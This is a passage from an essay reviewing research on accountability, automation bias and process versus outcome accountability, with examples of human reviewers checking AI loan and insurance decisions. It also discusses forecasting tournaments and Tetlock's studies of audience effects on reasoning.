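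In a hypothetical group of 100 pilots, 40 are conscientious by temperament. The conscientious pilots double-check automated advice 80 percent of the time and the others 30 percent, whether or not they feel accountable. But 30 of the 40 conscientious pilots feel accountable, compared with 15 of the other 60. As a result, the pilots who feel accountable double-check 63 percent of the time and the rest 39 percent. If an airline saw this gap and paid for a campaign to make all its pilots feel accountable, the pilots would not double-check any more often.

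Flying carefully could also have made pilots more likely to say afterward that they had felt accountable. Their reports call for caution too, because when the pilots described their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there.

An earlier report from the same group, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), found less automation bias in a simulated cockpit among people who perceived themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance than among those who didn't. This is also a correlation, so it doesn't establish the causal effect that the title implies.

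But the pilots' experiment doesn't show that imposed accountability is useless. A professional pilot in a research simulator probably expects somebody to evaluate the flight, whatever the experimenter says beforehand. If both groups already felt accountable, the experiment compared pilots in much the same state of mind. Kupfer and colleagues note that Skitka's group had this problem in its own studies, because participants expect an evaluation anyway.

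An experiment can test whether feeling accountable makes people check automated advice more carefully. It can tell a random subset of participants that they will be held accountable for their decisions, then measure how accountable everyone feels and how carefully they check the advice. If the instruction changes neither, it was too weak to test the theory. If it makes people feel more accountable but they don't check more carefully, that counts against the theory.

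### Telling reviewers that they are responsible

Kupfer and colleagues used a design close to this one. They asked 93 people in Austria, nine in ten of them full-time students, to play a personnel manager. For each of two jobs, a dashboard scored ten applicants, and participants had up to ten minutes to choose the best five. Each time, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it had failed to recognize an academic title. Participants could discover these mistakes only by clicking through to the applicants' details, and the software logged every click.

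All the participants read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to verify the assessment. Another group read that EU data protection law gives applicants the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision, and that participants therefore had to verify the dashboard's assessment. Participants in this group also read "You are responsible for the selection decision" and were told that they would be asked about their reasoning.

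| Average per participant | Basic description | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds on applicants' chatbot interviews, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Right applicants chosen out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The people who read the notice about their responsibility did not check significantly more than those who read only the basic description. They did agree more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under data protection law (3.5 against 2.6 on a five-point scale). But only this group had read about the law, so the question may partly have measured whether they remembered the notice.

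The warning about errors looks better, but by less than the table suggests. Four of 18 measures of checking across the two jobs differed significantly between the warned group and the group with the basic description, and the warned group did not choose better applicants. The task was probably too easy to show a benefit, since all the groups averaged more than four right choices out of five.

With about 30 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects, so the responsibility notice may still have had a modest benefit. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the notice may have failed because it stressed responsibility for the decision rather than for how people reached it. A separate body of research examines this distinction.

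Skitka had seen a similar pattern more than two decades earlier, in another experiment from the NASA project. In it, 144 students did the simulated flight task, alone or in pairs. The experimenters told some of them that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group also had to verify the instructions, but first learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Out of six possible commission errors, students who could verify made an average of 3.84, those who had to verify made 3.31, and those who had also learned about the errors made 2.59. Only this last group did significantly better than the others. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen had no effect on either kind of error, and none of the training reduced omission errors.

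One plausible reason is that reviewers who are told to check don't learn where the software tends to go wrong. A doctor who is told only that she is responsible for a denial has reason to worry about it but doesn't know what to check. If she knew that the software often overlooks earlier failed treatments, she could look for them in the patient's records.

### Paying people to be right

In many recent experiments, participants lose money if they are wrong. This ensures that mistakes have a cost, but it tests only part of accountability because participants never have to explain themselves to anyone.

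In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) paid 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each worker first judged a review alone, then saw the AI's verdict and made a final decision. The researchers had chosen the reviews so that half the AI's verdicts were wrong. All workers earned a $0.50 bonus per correct answer. For a third of the reviews, they also lost $0.80 per wrong answer, and for another third, they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus.

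People threatened with losing money spent 40 percent longer on their first judgment and 10 percent longer considering the AI's verdict, but their accuracy barely changed. The threat made them slightly worse at sticking to a correct answer against wrong advice when the verdict came without an explanation, and somewhat worse still when it came with a written explanation from ChatGPT. When the software highlighted the words behind its verdict, the threat didn't affect how well people stuck to correct answers, and it helped them accept correct advice.

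The extra time was of little use because accountability can at most make reviewers want to find the error, and these reviewers had little means of finding it. Unaided people are right about 55 percent of the time on this task, which is hardly better than guessing, and the reviewers had nothing else to look up.

The time limit did more harm. With a limit of 30 seconds, people took about 20, and their accuracy fell. One said of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision". This fits the older finding about students held accountable for speed, although a time limit is a different kind of pressure.

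In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied how advice from a language model affects people's readiness to admit that they don't know an answer. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total, using six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose a model that almost always got these questions wrong. Participants could decline to answer, and in three of the experiments some gained $0.10 for each correct answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one.

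In the second of these three experiments, which had 843 participants, the researchers reminded participants of the money at stake before every question. The stakes reduced requests for the AI's advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and raised the share of correct answers from 11 to 16 percent and the share of questions people declined to answer from 2 to 8 percent. But people playing for the same stakes without access to the AI answered 27 percent correctly and declined 41 percent. The money therefore reversed only a small part of the harm done by the AI's advice.

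Marcoccia and colleagues draw a parallel with Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's accountable students, but the parallel is loose because they did not record whether their own participants looked anything up. The model was also nearly always wrong, so anyone who trusted it less would have scored better without checking any answers. An experiment can show scrutiny only if it also includes cases in which the AI is right.

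*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) describes experiments on what Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender", uncritically accepting an AI's answer in place of one's own reasoning. Participants solved seven short reasoning problems, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. They could consult a chatbot that, at random, either gave the correct answer or confidently gave the intuitive one.

In the third experiment, 450 people took part online. Some earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each problem whether they were right. The others received neither incentives nor feedback. Among people who consulted the chatbot, incentives and feedback together raised the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that they overrode from 20.0 to 42.3 percent. The share of its right answers that they overrode fell from 12.4 to 7.8 percent.

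This is the best evidence in the recent work that something like accountability can improve scrutiny, because people rejected more bad answers and fewer good ones. Putting these rates into the formulas from signal detection theory gives a sensitivity of about 0.3 without incentives and feedback and about 1.2 with them. (These are rough figures, since they pool many people and include only the problems on which someone chose to ask the chatbot.)

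This result may not apply to the workplace. Shaw and Nave did not vary incentives and feedback separately, so the improvement may be largely due to the feedback. A person who learns within seconds that the chatbot has misled her has an obvious reason to distrust it next time, but the insurance doctor seldom learns what happened to a patient.

The other problem is that people with incentives and feedback still did much worse when the chatbot was wrong. They were right 64.2 percent of the time on a problem they solved without the chatbot, but only 45.5 percent of the time when it was available and had the wrong answer. That gap is about 19 percentage points, compared with about 12 points for people without incentives and feedback (42.4 against 30.7 percent). Incentives and feedback improved accuracy in both cases but didn't narrow the gap.

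### When the algorithm is easier to defend

In all these experiments, the hoped-for result of accountability was that people would accept wrong advice less often. But someone who expects to be questioned may also look for the answer that is easiest to justify, which may be the machine's.

Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked people to estimate the value of a house, imagining that it was theirs. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell. Others had to report it on an application for a business loan, where they could expect an outsider to examine it. After making a first estimate, participants saw one from either an online valuation algorithm or a human estate agent, and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far people moved:

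$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If someone first estimates $300,000, sees advice of $340,000 and settles on $330,000, the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

When participants had no information about the adviser's accuracy, they relied more on the algorithm for the loan application than for the decision to sell. Aghazadeh and colleagues attribute this to a wish to appear objective. In a follow-up experiment using the loan application, people whose goal was to be objective preferred the algorithm to the human more strongly than people whose goal was to be accurate.

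Seeing a high but imperfect accuracy rate made people rely more on the human agent in both settings. It also made them rely more on the algorithm, but the increase was smaller for the loan application than for deciding whether to sell. The researchers suggest that people who expect to justify an estimate think harder about the possibility that the algorithm is wrong once they see that its accuracy is imperfect.

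The researchers assumed that a loan application creates more accountability than a sale, but the two differ in other ways, including the possible consequences of a mistake. Weight of advice also can't be used to distinguish scrutiny from deference, since people should move towards good advice. Still, if following the software is the safer choice for the insurance doctor, making her more accountable could lead her to sign more of its denials.

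An experiment now under way may help to separate these effects. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026) is a registered trial at the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore in which people forecast product demand with an AI tool. Some participants learn that they are responsible for the tool's errors, while others learn that a separate analytics team is responsible. A second experiment will vary who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output. Each experiment should have about 400 participants, and the trial is due to run until December 2027.

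### How much an employer should expect

An employer who wants reviewers to catch more errors has some reason to hold them accountable for accuracy. The most direct support comes from experiments in the 1990s, in which students used simple automation and could plainly see the right answer. None of these experiments tested experienced professionals who reviewed a modern AI system's output and then explained their decisions to a superior. The pilots are the closest case, and making them accountable did not measurably help them.

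The newer experiments with money may also make incentives look more effective than they would be at work. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, so a careful reader could gain from checking about half its answers. If an AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases, the same reward for catching an error gives a reviewer one-tenth of the incentive to check any particular case. Even with a bonus and instant feedback, people who consulted the chatbot accepted 58 percent of its wrong answers. An insurer that needs its doctors to stop nearly every wrongful denial probably can't achieve that by making each doctor more answerable.

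## Accountability for the process and for the outcome

An employer who holds reviewers accountable must also decide what to hold them accountable for. Under process accountability, an evaluator judges how a person reached a decision, while under outcome accountability, the evaluator judges how the decision turned out. Psychologists have mostly favoured process accountability, but the evidence for it is weaker than its reputation suggests, and a large, unusually long experiment found that outcome accountability worked better.

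### One refused loan, judged in two ways

A bank's software proposes refusing a loan to a self-employed electrician because his income looks too low. A reviewer approves the refusal, and her manager later evaluates her work.

Under process accountability, the manager asks what the reviewer examined, such as whether she opened the electrician's bank statements or checked that the software had counted the income from all his customers. If she did this and reasonably concluded that he couldn't afford the loan, she has done well, even if he borrows the same amount elsewhere and repays it. Under outcome accountability, the manager asks only whether the refusal proved right. It counts against her if the electrician repays another lender, however carefully she read his file, and in her favour if he goes bankrupt, even if she never opened it.

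The best argument for judging the process is that the reviewer controls it. She can decide to open the bank statements, but she can't foresee that the electrician will break a leg. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on evaluating intelligence analysts, report a common warning that holding people responsible for outcomes beyond their control is unfair and demoralizing. Doing so may also make people stick to the consensus, on the theory that their employer can't fire everyone. For a reviewer of AI decisions, the nearest thing to a consensus is the software's recommendation.

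Process accountability also gives the reviewer guidance on how to do the review. The psychologists Siegel-Jacobs and Yates likened outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, because it sets a goal without any guidance on how to reach it. A manager can also examine the process in every case, including the many in which the software was right and even a careless reviewer would have reached the correct result.

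Advocates of outcome accountability reply that the bank wants correct decisions, not well-documented ones. A reviewer who is accountable for making correct decisions is free to look for errors that nobody anticipated when writing the procedure, such as the software misreading invoices from one accounting package. Tetlock and Mellers add that outcome accountability can protect dissenters. A reviewer who overrides the software far more often than her colleagues may look difficult or careless, but checking how often she was right can show that her overrides were justified.

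But people can manipulate outcomes too. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if their division's earnings rose from the previous year. They produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying for services before receiving them, both at a cost to the company. A loan reviewer could take the easiest cases, or argue that each of her mistakes was a borderline call.

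### The laboratory evidence for judging the process

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates published an early comparison of process and outcome accountability in 1996. Their participants estimated probabilities in a task about other people's attitudes. Those who had to account for their method gave more accurate probabilities than those who had to account for their results.

This is weaker evidence for process accountability than it seems. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) reports that process accountability did not improve overall accuracy compared with no accountability. In one experiment it improved calibration, meaning that things people called 70 percent likely turned out true closer to 70 percent of the time. In the other, it improved discrimination, which is how well the probabilities separate true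 answers from false ones.

The comparison with outcome accountability also has problems. Sluga, in *Hour of Judgment*, a 2021 dissertation at Erasmus University Rotterdam, points out that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates created outcome accountability by promising money to the five most accurate participants. Rewarding only the top five gives someone in the middle of the field a reason to gamble on extreme answers. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates also excluded a fairly large number of people from the outcome group for failing a check that they understood what they were accountable for, which could have biased the result.

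De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga tested in 2011 whether the answer depends on the kind of task. They distinguished two ways of judging a case from several pieces of information, which psychologists call cues. In cue abstraction, a person works out how much each cue matters and adds up the results. For example, a loan reviewer might subtract a set number of points for each missed payment and a different number for each existing debt. In exemplar memory, a person recalls similar past cases and expects the new one to turn out the same way.

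Cue abstraction suits elemental tasks, in which each cue has a fixed weight, but works poorly in configural tasks, in which a cue's importance depends on the others. For example, an irregular income may be harmless for an applicant with large savings and alarming for one with large debts, so no fixed weight is right for it.

The experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues had one task of each kind, and their formulas make the difference easy to see. Participants estimated how poisonous a cartoon bug was from four features, such as the length of its legs, each scored from 0 to 5. In the elemental task, the answer was

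$$y = 4x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4$$

and in the configural task it was

$$y = \frac{4x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4 + 2x_1x_2x_3 + x_2x_3x_4}{8.5}$$

In the elemental task, one more point on the third feature always adds 2 to the answer. In the configural task, it adds about 0.2 if the other features are all zero, but about 6 if the first two are at their maximum and the fourth is zero, so there is no fixed weight to find.

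De Langhe and colleagues had people predict the popularity of phones designed for elderly customers from cues such as colour and shape. Participants learned the true popularity after each prediction. Some expected to explain how to determine a phone's popularity and to be judged only on the quality of that argument, while others expected to be judged only on their accuracy. In the elemental version of the task, people who were accountable for their process made better predictions. They also described their thinking as more deliberate.

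This advantage disappeared in the configural version, though reviews disagree about how the two groups then compared. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, write that outcome accountability increased performance on configural tasks. Sluga reports that the two groups were about equally accurate, as do Hoffmann and colleagues. On either account, people benefited from expecting to explain their method only when adding up the cues was a good way to judge.

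Sluga repeated the elemental task at the same university with similar participants, after one of the original researchers had reviewed the materials. People held accountable for their process were again more accurate on average and again reported more deliberate thinking, but both effects were about half as large as in the original, and their uncertainty intervals included zero. These people spent less than half a second longer on each prediction, so the extra deliberation was slight. In a second version of the task, two of the four cues were useless, as some of the information in a real loan file might be, and the difference in accuracy was even smaller.

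Sluga's replication tested only the elemental task, so it provides no evidence about the configural result. It weakly supports the advantage of process accountability in simple tasks. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, who also used the phone task, found no significant effect of accountability on people's judgments.

Hoffmann and colleagues compared process accountability with no accountability. In 20 randomly chosen learning trials out of 250, one group had to explain their estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it. In the elemental task, which had 110 participants, the average error in the final test was 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 50 for people who had to explain, against 5.8 for those who never did. In the configural task, which had 144 participants, it was 6.2 against 5.5. The analysis favoured the hypothesis that explaining had no effect on accuracy. Explaining made people slightly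 less confident, but only about the estimate they had just explained.

Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that process accountability may not improve judgment much and that outcome accountability may make it worse, which would reconcile these results with the earlier ones. But everyone in their experiments earned money for accuracy, so the experiments tested what process accountability adds when people already have a reason to be right. That is arguably closer to the situation in a bank, where reviewers know that accuracy matters before anyone asks about their methods.

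Two more of Sluga's experiments are relevant to the loan reviewer. In one, people had to combine historical information with feedback on whether their decisions were right. People held accountable for outcomes made slightly better decisions, even in a version where weighing all the information was the best strategy and process accountability should have helped most. In the other, professional loan officers chose between pairs of fictional companies while a camera tracked their eyes. Most already looked at all or nearly all of the information on the screen. Some evidence suggested that officers in a high-accountability condition looked at more of it, but the sample was too small and the accountability too hypothetical to support a firm conclusion.

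Sluga found no strong reason in the dissertation's results to prefer either form of accountability. Sluga suspects that part of the published advantage of process accountability comes from researchers publishing positive results and not the others. That is hard to check, but there were almost no independent replications before Sluga's, and the original effect shrank in the first attempt to replicate it.

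### Ten months of forecasting

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, which gave participants little time to learn from their mistakes. In 2017, Chang and colleagues published a ten-month experiment, part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services. Its 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. They gave probabilities, could write down their reasons, and could update their forecasts until each question closed.

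The forecasters in the main comparison first took a 90-minute course on good forecasting practice, which taught them, for instance, to ask how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their process, their accuracy, or both equally.

Half of the process score measured activities that had correlated with accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as updating forecasts often and citing many links. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated the written reasons on usefulness and on how well they applied the course. This was a more serious attempt to define a good process than most employers could make.

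The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. If someone gives an event a 75 percent chance and it happens, the score is $(1-0.75)^2 + (0-0.25)^2 = 0.125$. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50 percent forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast (lower is better) | How often their written reasons led a reader to update |
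|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |

Forecasters held accountable for accuracy did best as a group, and their lead over those held accountable for process was larger on later questions. The difference between individuals in these two groups was much smaller, at about 0.018 points. Individuals held accountable for both were about as accurate as those held accountable for accuracy alone. A group with no accountability scored 0.41, worse than all the others, but this comparison is less reliable because its members had joined by a different route and had no training.

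In every group, the forecasters who reported using the course's guidelines were more accurate, but the group with the strongest incentive to use them was the least accurate. Good forecasters may be more likely to choose a good process, so rewarding people for following one won't necessarily make their forecasts more accurate. The same caution applies to the finding about pilots who felt accountable.

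The process group did become better at explaining its forecasts. Its written reasons were the most likely to change a reader's forecast, and most changes were improvements. But when readers changed their forecasts, the process group's reasons improved their accuracy no more than another group's did. A manager who ranked the groups by how convincing they were would have put them in the wrong order.

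Feedback may explain Chang and colleagues' result as much as accountability does. Forecasters held accountable for accuracy received a score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. The process group learned how the questions turned out but didn't receive its own accuracy scores until the season ended. As in Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment, the people who had a reason to be accurate also had better information about whether they were.

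### Four errors a month

Forecasters learn the outcome of every question they forecast. Far fewer outcomes can distinguish a careful loan reviewer from a careless one, because the two reach different decisions mainly when the software is wrong.

Suppose two reviewers each handle 200 cases a month and the software is wrong in 2 percent of them, so each receives about four errors. A careful reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors misses 1.6 a month on average, while a careless one who catches 20 percent misses 3.2, twice as many.

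One month's results are far less clear, because the number of errors in each reviewer's pile varies, and so does the number she happens to catch. If the errors are independent and every missed error is discovered, the careful reviewer misses fewer than the careless one in about 69 percent of months. They tie in about 15 percent, and the careless reviewer looks better in about 16 percent. A manager who ranks them by one month's results will fail to identify the better reviewer almost a third of the time, even though one is three times as good at catching errors.

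Comparing the reviewers over a full year would solve this problem if every missed error came to light. The careful reviewer would miss about 19 errors and the careless one about 38, and the careless reviewer would have less than a 1 percent chance of doing as well or better. But for refused loans, it is far from true that every error comes to light, because the bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. If all the errors were wrongful refusals and applicants complained 5 percent of the time, the rate at which Cigna expected its patients to appeal, a year would bring about one complaint against the careful reviewer and two against the careless one.

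The outcomes the bank does see are also noisy. Suppose it wants to lend to anyone with less than a 10 percent risk of default. A reviewer who overrides the refusal of an applicant with a 5 percent risk has made the right decision, but one in 20 such borrowers will default, making the decision look wrong. If she approves an applicant with a 30 percent risk, she has made a mistake, but seven in ten such borrowers will repay and nobody will notice the mistake.

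Tetlock and Mellers describe this problem with an equation from economics, $y = a + e$, where $y$ is what the employer gets, $a$ is the employee's effort and $e$ is luck. An employer who can see only $y$ pays partly for luck. The larger $e$ is, the more employees will prefer a fixed salary to a bonus for results, because the bonus depends more on luck.

They also list standard objections to scoring analysts on accuracy, and two apply closely to loans. First, nobody can tell whether a forecast about a policy was right if the government never adopted the policy, just as nobody can tell whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. Second, some predictions are self-fulfilling. If the electrician's business fails because he couldn't borrow, his bankruptcy will make the refusal seem justified.

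Worse, the outcomes are missing only when the reviewer approves a refusal, so the bank will probably never find out if she was wrong to approve it. If she overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, everyone will know. Like the insurance doctor, she is safest following the software and has almost nothing to gain from checking it. Holding her accountable for the visible outcomes would therefore encourage her to rubber-stamp refusals. The bank could correct this only by finding some of the errors she lets through, for example by planting known errors in her work.

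### How process accountability becomes box-ticking

When few outcomes are available, judging reviewers on their process seems the obvious alternative, but they may learn to produce evidence of a good process without following one.

Tetlock and Mellers studied this problem in US intelligence agencies, which in 2007 had official standards for analysts' work. Analysts had to describe how reliable their sources were, express their uncertainty properly, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. The standards also called for accurate judgments, with the caveat that accuracy is sometimes hard to establish, but they emphasized process. An analyst who sincerely followed these rules would probably do better work than one who didn't.

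Process accountability can fail when analysts put their effort into convincing superiors that their methods are rigorous, which leaves less for understanding the world. Colleagues who review each other's drafts may approve them as a mutual favour. They may also miss errors because they all think alike, or because someone senior has intimidated them. An opinionated manager can suppress inconvenient information even when all the required documents are in order. Tetlock and Mellers warn that the result can be a facade of rigour meant to deflect annoying questions from outsiders.

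Supervisors can undermine process accountability even when they act in good faith. If a supervisor already has a theory about the right answer, an analyst who reaches a different one may seem to have used a poor method. The supervisor is then judging analysts by whether they agree with the theory, not by how well they reasoned.

The same thing could happen at the bank. The manager wants the reviewer to check the electrician's income, but he can't see her thinking, so he requires her to open the bank statements and tick a box. The software records whether she opened them. If she has a long queue to clear, she can comply most quickly by opening the statements, closing them and ticking the box. The records would then show that she followed the process perfectly, even though she only rubber-stamped the decision. Written reasons would be harder to fake, but Hoffmann and colleagues found almost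 no relationship between the quality of people's explanations and the accuracy of their judgments.

Most laboratory experiments can't show this decay because they don't give people a procedure to imitate. Patil and colleagues observe that participants typically expect to explain their methods but don't know which methods the evaluator considers good. That uncertainty may account for much of the benefit, since the safest preparation is to think the matter through. Employers remove it when they write down what a good review looks like. Sluga notes an exception in which researchers gave people a specific procedure that was wrong for the task, and outcome accountability produced better performance.

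Patil and colleagues also suspect that experimenters have treated the two groups differently in tone. People who answer for their process often expect an interview with someone interested in how they think, while people who answer for outcomes often just get a score and perhaps a bonus. If being taken seriously makes people try harder, some of the apparent benefit of process accountability comes from respect. A bank that monitors how long each document stays open might lose that part of the benefit, because it would be using process accountability without the respect.

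The evidence that process measures deteriorate over time is less direct than the laboratory evidence. Tetlock and Mellers argue from research on how organizations behave, not from an experiment that observed the deterioration. Still, the mechanism requires only that reviewers are busy and that their records are easier to check than their attention, which is true of most offices.

### Combining the two

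Tetlock and Mellers don't think anyone can work out the best accountability system from first principles, and they favour testing combinations of process and outcome accountability. Their main example is risk-adjusted return on capital, a system first used at Bankers Trust in the 1970s. Under this system, a firm limits the risks its employees may take with its money but rewards them for profits made within those limits. An employee who makes a fortune by breaking the rules can still lose his job.

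The bank could treat its review procedure in the same way. The reviewer would have to examine the applicant's income in every case, even after a lucky run of good outcomes. Beyond that, the bank would reward her for being right and let her decide what else to check. This keeps the list of required checks short and gives her a reason to look for errors that the list doesn't mention.

Tetlock and Mellers suggest letting process count for more in some settings and accuracy in others. They also want managers to tell analysts how many false alarms are worth tolerating to avoid one missed event. A loan reviewer similarly needs to know how many bad loans the bank would accept to avoid one wrongful refusal. Without that guidance, she will probably guess from which mistakes get people into trouble.

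Their most ambitious proposal is a series of open competitions between methods of analysis, scored on accuracy. The contests would cover rare and common events, stable and unstable conditions, near and distant dates, mistakes with different consequences, and questions ranging from one leader's decision to the fate of a country. They expect no method to win all of them. The forecasting tournament that Chang and colleagues studied was roughly this kind of competition.

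For a bank, this idea is most useful as a way to test procedures rather than people. One reviewer's outcomes are too few to judge her by, but ten reviewers with 200 cases a month see about 480 errors in a year. If half of them used one checklist and half another, each group would see about 240 errors. If reviewers caught 50 percent of the errors with one checklist and 60 percent with the other, the 10-point gap would slightly exceed the 95 percent margin of error of about 9 points. The bank could judge its checklists by outcomes and its reviewers mainly by whether they follow the better checklist in earnest. It would still need a way to find out which decisions were wrong.

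Under a hybrid system, people may concentrate on one standard and ignore the other, or take too long to decide. Neither problem was obvious in the forecasting tournament. Individuals who answered for both process and accuracy were about as accurate as those who answered for accuracy alone, and their explanations were nearly as persuasive as the process group's. That is a good result for a first attempt at an even split, although the forecasters had frequent feedback that most reviewers lack.

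### What applies to reviewing AI

When AI errors are rare, it is hard to tell careful reviewers from careless ones by their outcomes, and it gets harder as the software improves. This follows from arithmetic and needs no further experiment. If the error rate falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, each reviewer will see about five errors a year, and it will take ten times as many cases to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one.

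The tournament's lesson about feedback probably applies here too. Outcome accountability is more likely to work when mistakes show up quickly and clearly. An engineer who approves a faulty change to a program may find out within minutes, when a test fails. The loan reviewer may never learn of her mistakes, so her employer will have to rely more on process or create outcomes it can measure.

The advantage of process accountability in simple tasks is much less certain to carry over to reviewing AI decisions. In all of these experiments, people formed their own judgments from the evidence, without starting from a machine's answer. A reviewer who has to explain her process might reconsider the software's answer, or she might look for respectable reasons to agree with it, and we can't tell which from the experiments described here. The simple tasks may also be the wrong model. Software is already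 good at adding up cues with fixed weights, so its remaining errors may be concentrated in cases where the cues interact. If so, reviewers would be working mostly on configural problems, for which process accountability showed no advantage.

Chang and colleagues also argue that the more precisely an organization can define a good process, the more easily it can hand the work to an algorithm. If the bank can specify exactly how to check a self-employed applicant's income, it should probably have software do that for every application. The reviewer is most useful for catching errors that nobody has yet learned to describe, and a checklist is least able to show whether she looked for those.

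## Answering to an audience whose views are known or unknown

Whether a bank judges its loan reviewer on her process or her outcomes, she will also think about what her manager wants to hear. If she knows he dislikes overrides, she can please him by approving the software's refusals, but if she doesn't know which answer he prefers, she needs a decision she can defend whichever it is. The psychologist Philip Tetlock developed a theory based on this difference in the 1980s.

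### Three ways of coping with an audience

Tetlock assumed that people want the approval of those they answer to and prefer to get it with little mental effort. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of the 1985 essay that set out the theory, describes this as viewing the decision-maker as a politician.

Suppose an insurance doctor has to explain her decision about a knee operation to a colleague. If she knows the colleague thinks the insurer pays for too many of these operations, the easiest thing is to sign the drafted denial. Tetlock calls this shift toward the audience's view the acceptability heuristic. If she doesn't know what the colleague thinks, she can't take that shortcut, and she may engage in preemptive self-criticism, working through the objections to each answer before choosing one. If she has already signed the denial, she will probably engage in defensive bolstering,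 putting her effort into finding reasons why she was right.

Of these responses, only preemptive self-criticism looks much like scrutiny. People can also mix them, for instance by guessing the views of a colleague who hasn't shared them and moving partway toward that guess.

Tetlock published two experiments on this in 1983. In one, participants gave their opinions on controversial issues. Those who expected to justify themselves to a liberal or a conservative shifted their stated positions toward that person's, and their thinking became no more complex. Those who expected to justify themselves to someone whose views they didn't know kept their positions but thought in more complex ways.

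The other experiment tested whether it matters when people learn that they will be held accountable. Participants read the evidence from a murder trial in different orders and then judged the defendant's guilt. People usually give too much weight to whatever they read first, which psychologists call a primacy effect. Participants who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict showed no such effect, and they remembered the evidence better. Telling people only after they had read the evidence didn't help. Accountability seems to have changed how people took in the evidence, which it couldn't do once they had finished reading. An insurer that tells a doctor about an audit after she has read the file has probably told her too late.

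### Thinking before and after taking a position

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested all three responses together. They asked 325 students about four issues: affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some students answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their opinions to another student, who was a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they didn't know. Half the students wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and half stated a position first.

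Coders scored the written thoughts for integrative complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A student who only called the death penalty barbaric scored 1, and one who was torn between the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3. To score 5, a student had to relate such considerations to each other, for instance by supporting the death penalty only for especially vicious crimes and only when guilt was beyond doubt.

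| Whom students expected to face | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Position, thoughts first (7 = most liberal) | Position, position first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among students who wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, only those accountable to an audience whose views were unknown thought in clearly more complex ways. Those accountable to a liberal or a conservative shifted their positions toward that person's. Among students who stated a position first, accountability made thinking simpler, whoever the audience was.

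The students who stated a position first also knew from the start that they would have to explain themselves. Advance notice was not enough, because they did their thinking after they had committed themselves. The doctor is in much the same situation if the insurer's software makes her click "deny" before it asks for her reasons, even if she has known about the audit for months.

Students moved toward the audience's view only when they had time to think before stating a position, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected people to conform almost automatically. The thoughts the students wrote down accounted for part of the shift, so some students seem to have persuaded themselves of the audience's view. A doctor who conforms may likewise have sincere reasons for signing the denial and be able to recite them, which would make the conformity hard to spot.

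The unknown audience had a clear but modest effect. An average score of about 2 lies between seeing one side of an issue and recognizing two. The experiment also couldn't show whether anyone reached a better answer, because issues like the death penalty have no agreed right answer.

### Complex thought and correct answers

Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, used questions that had right answers. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items on a personality test and predicted how those people had answered other items. Participants who expected to justify their predictions were more accurate, and their confidence was more realistic.

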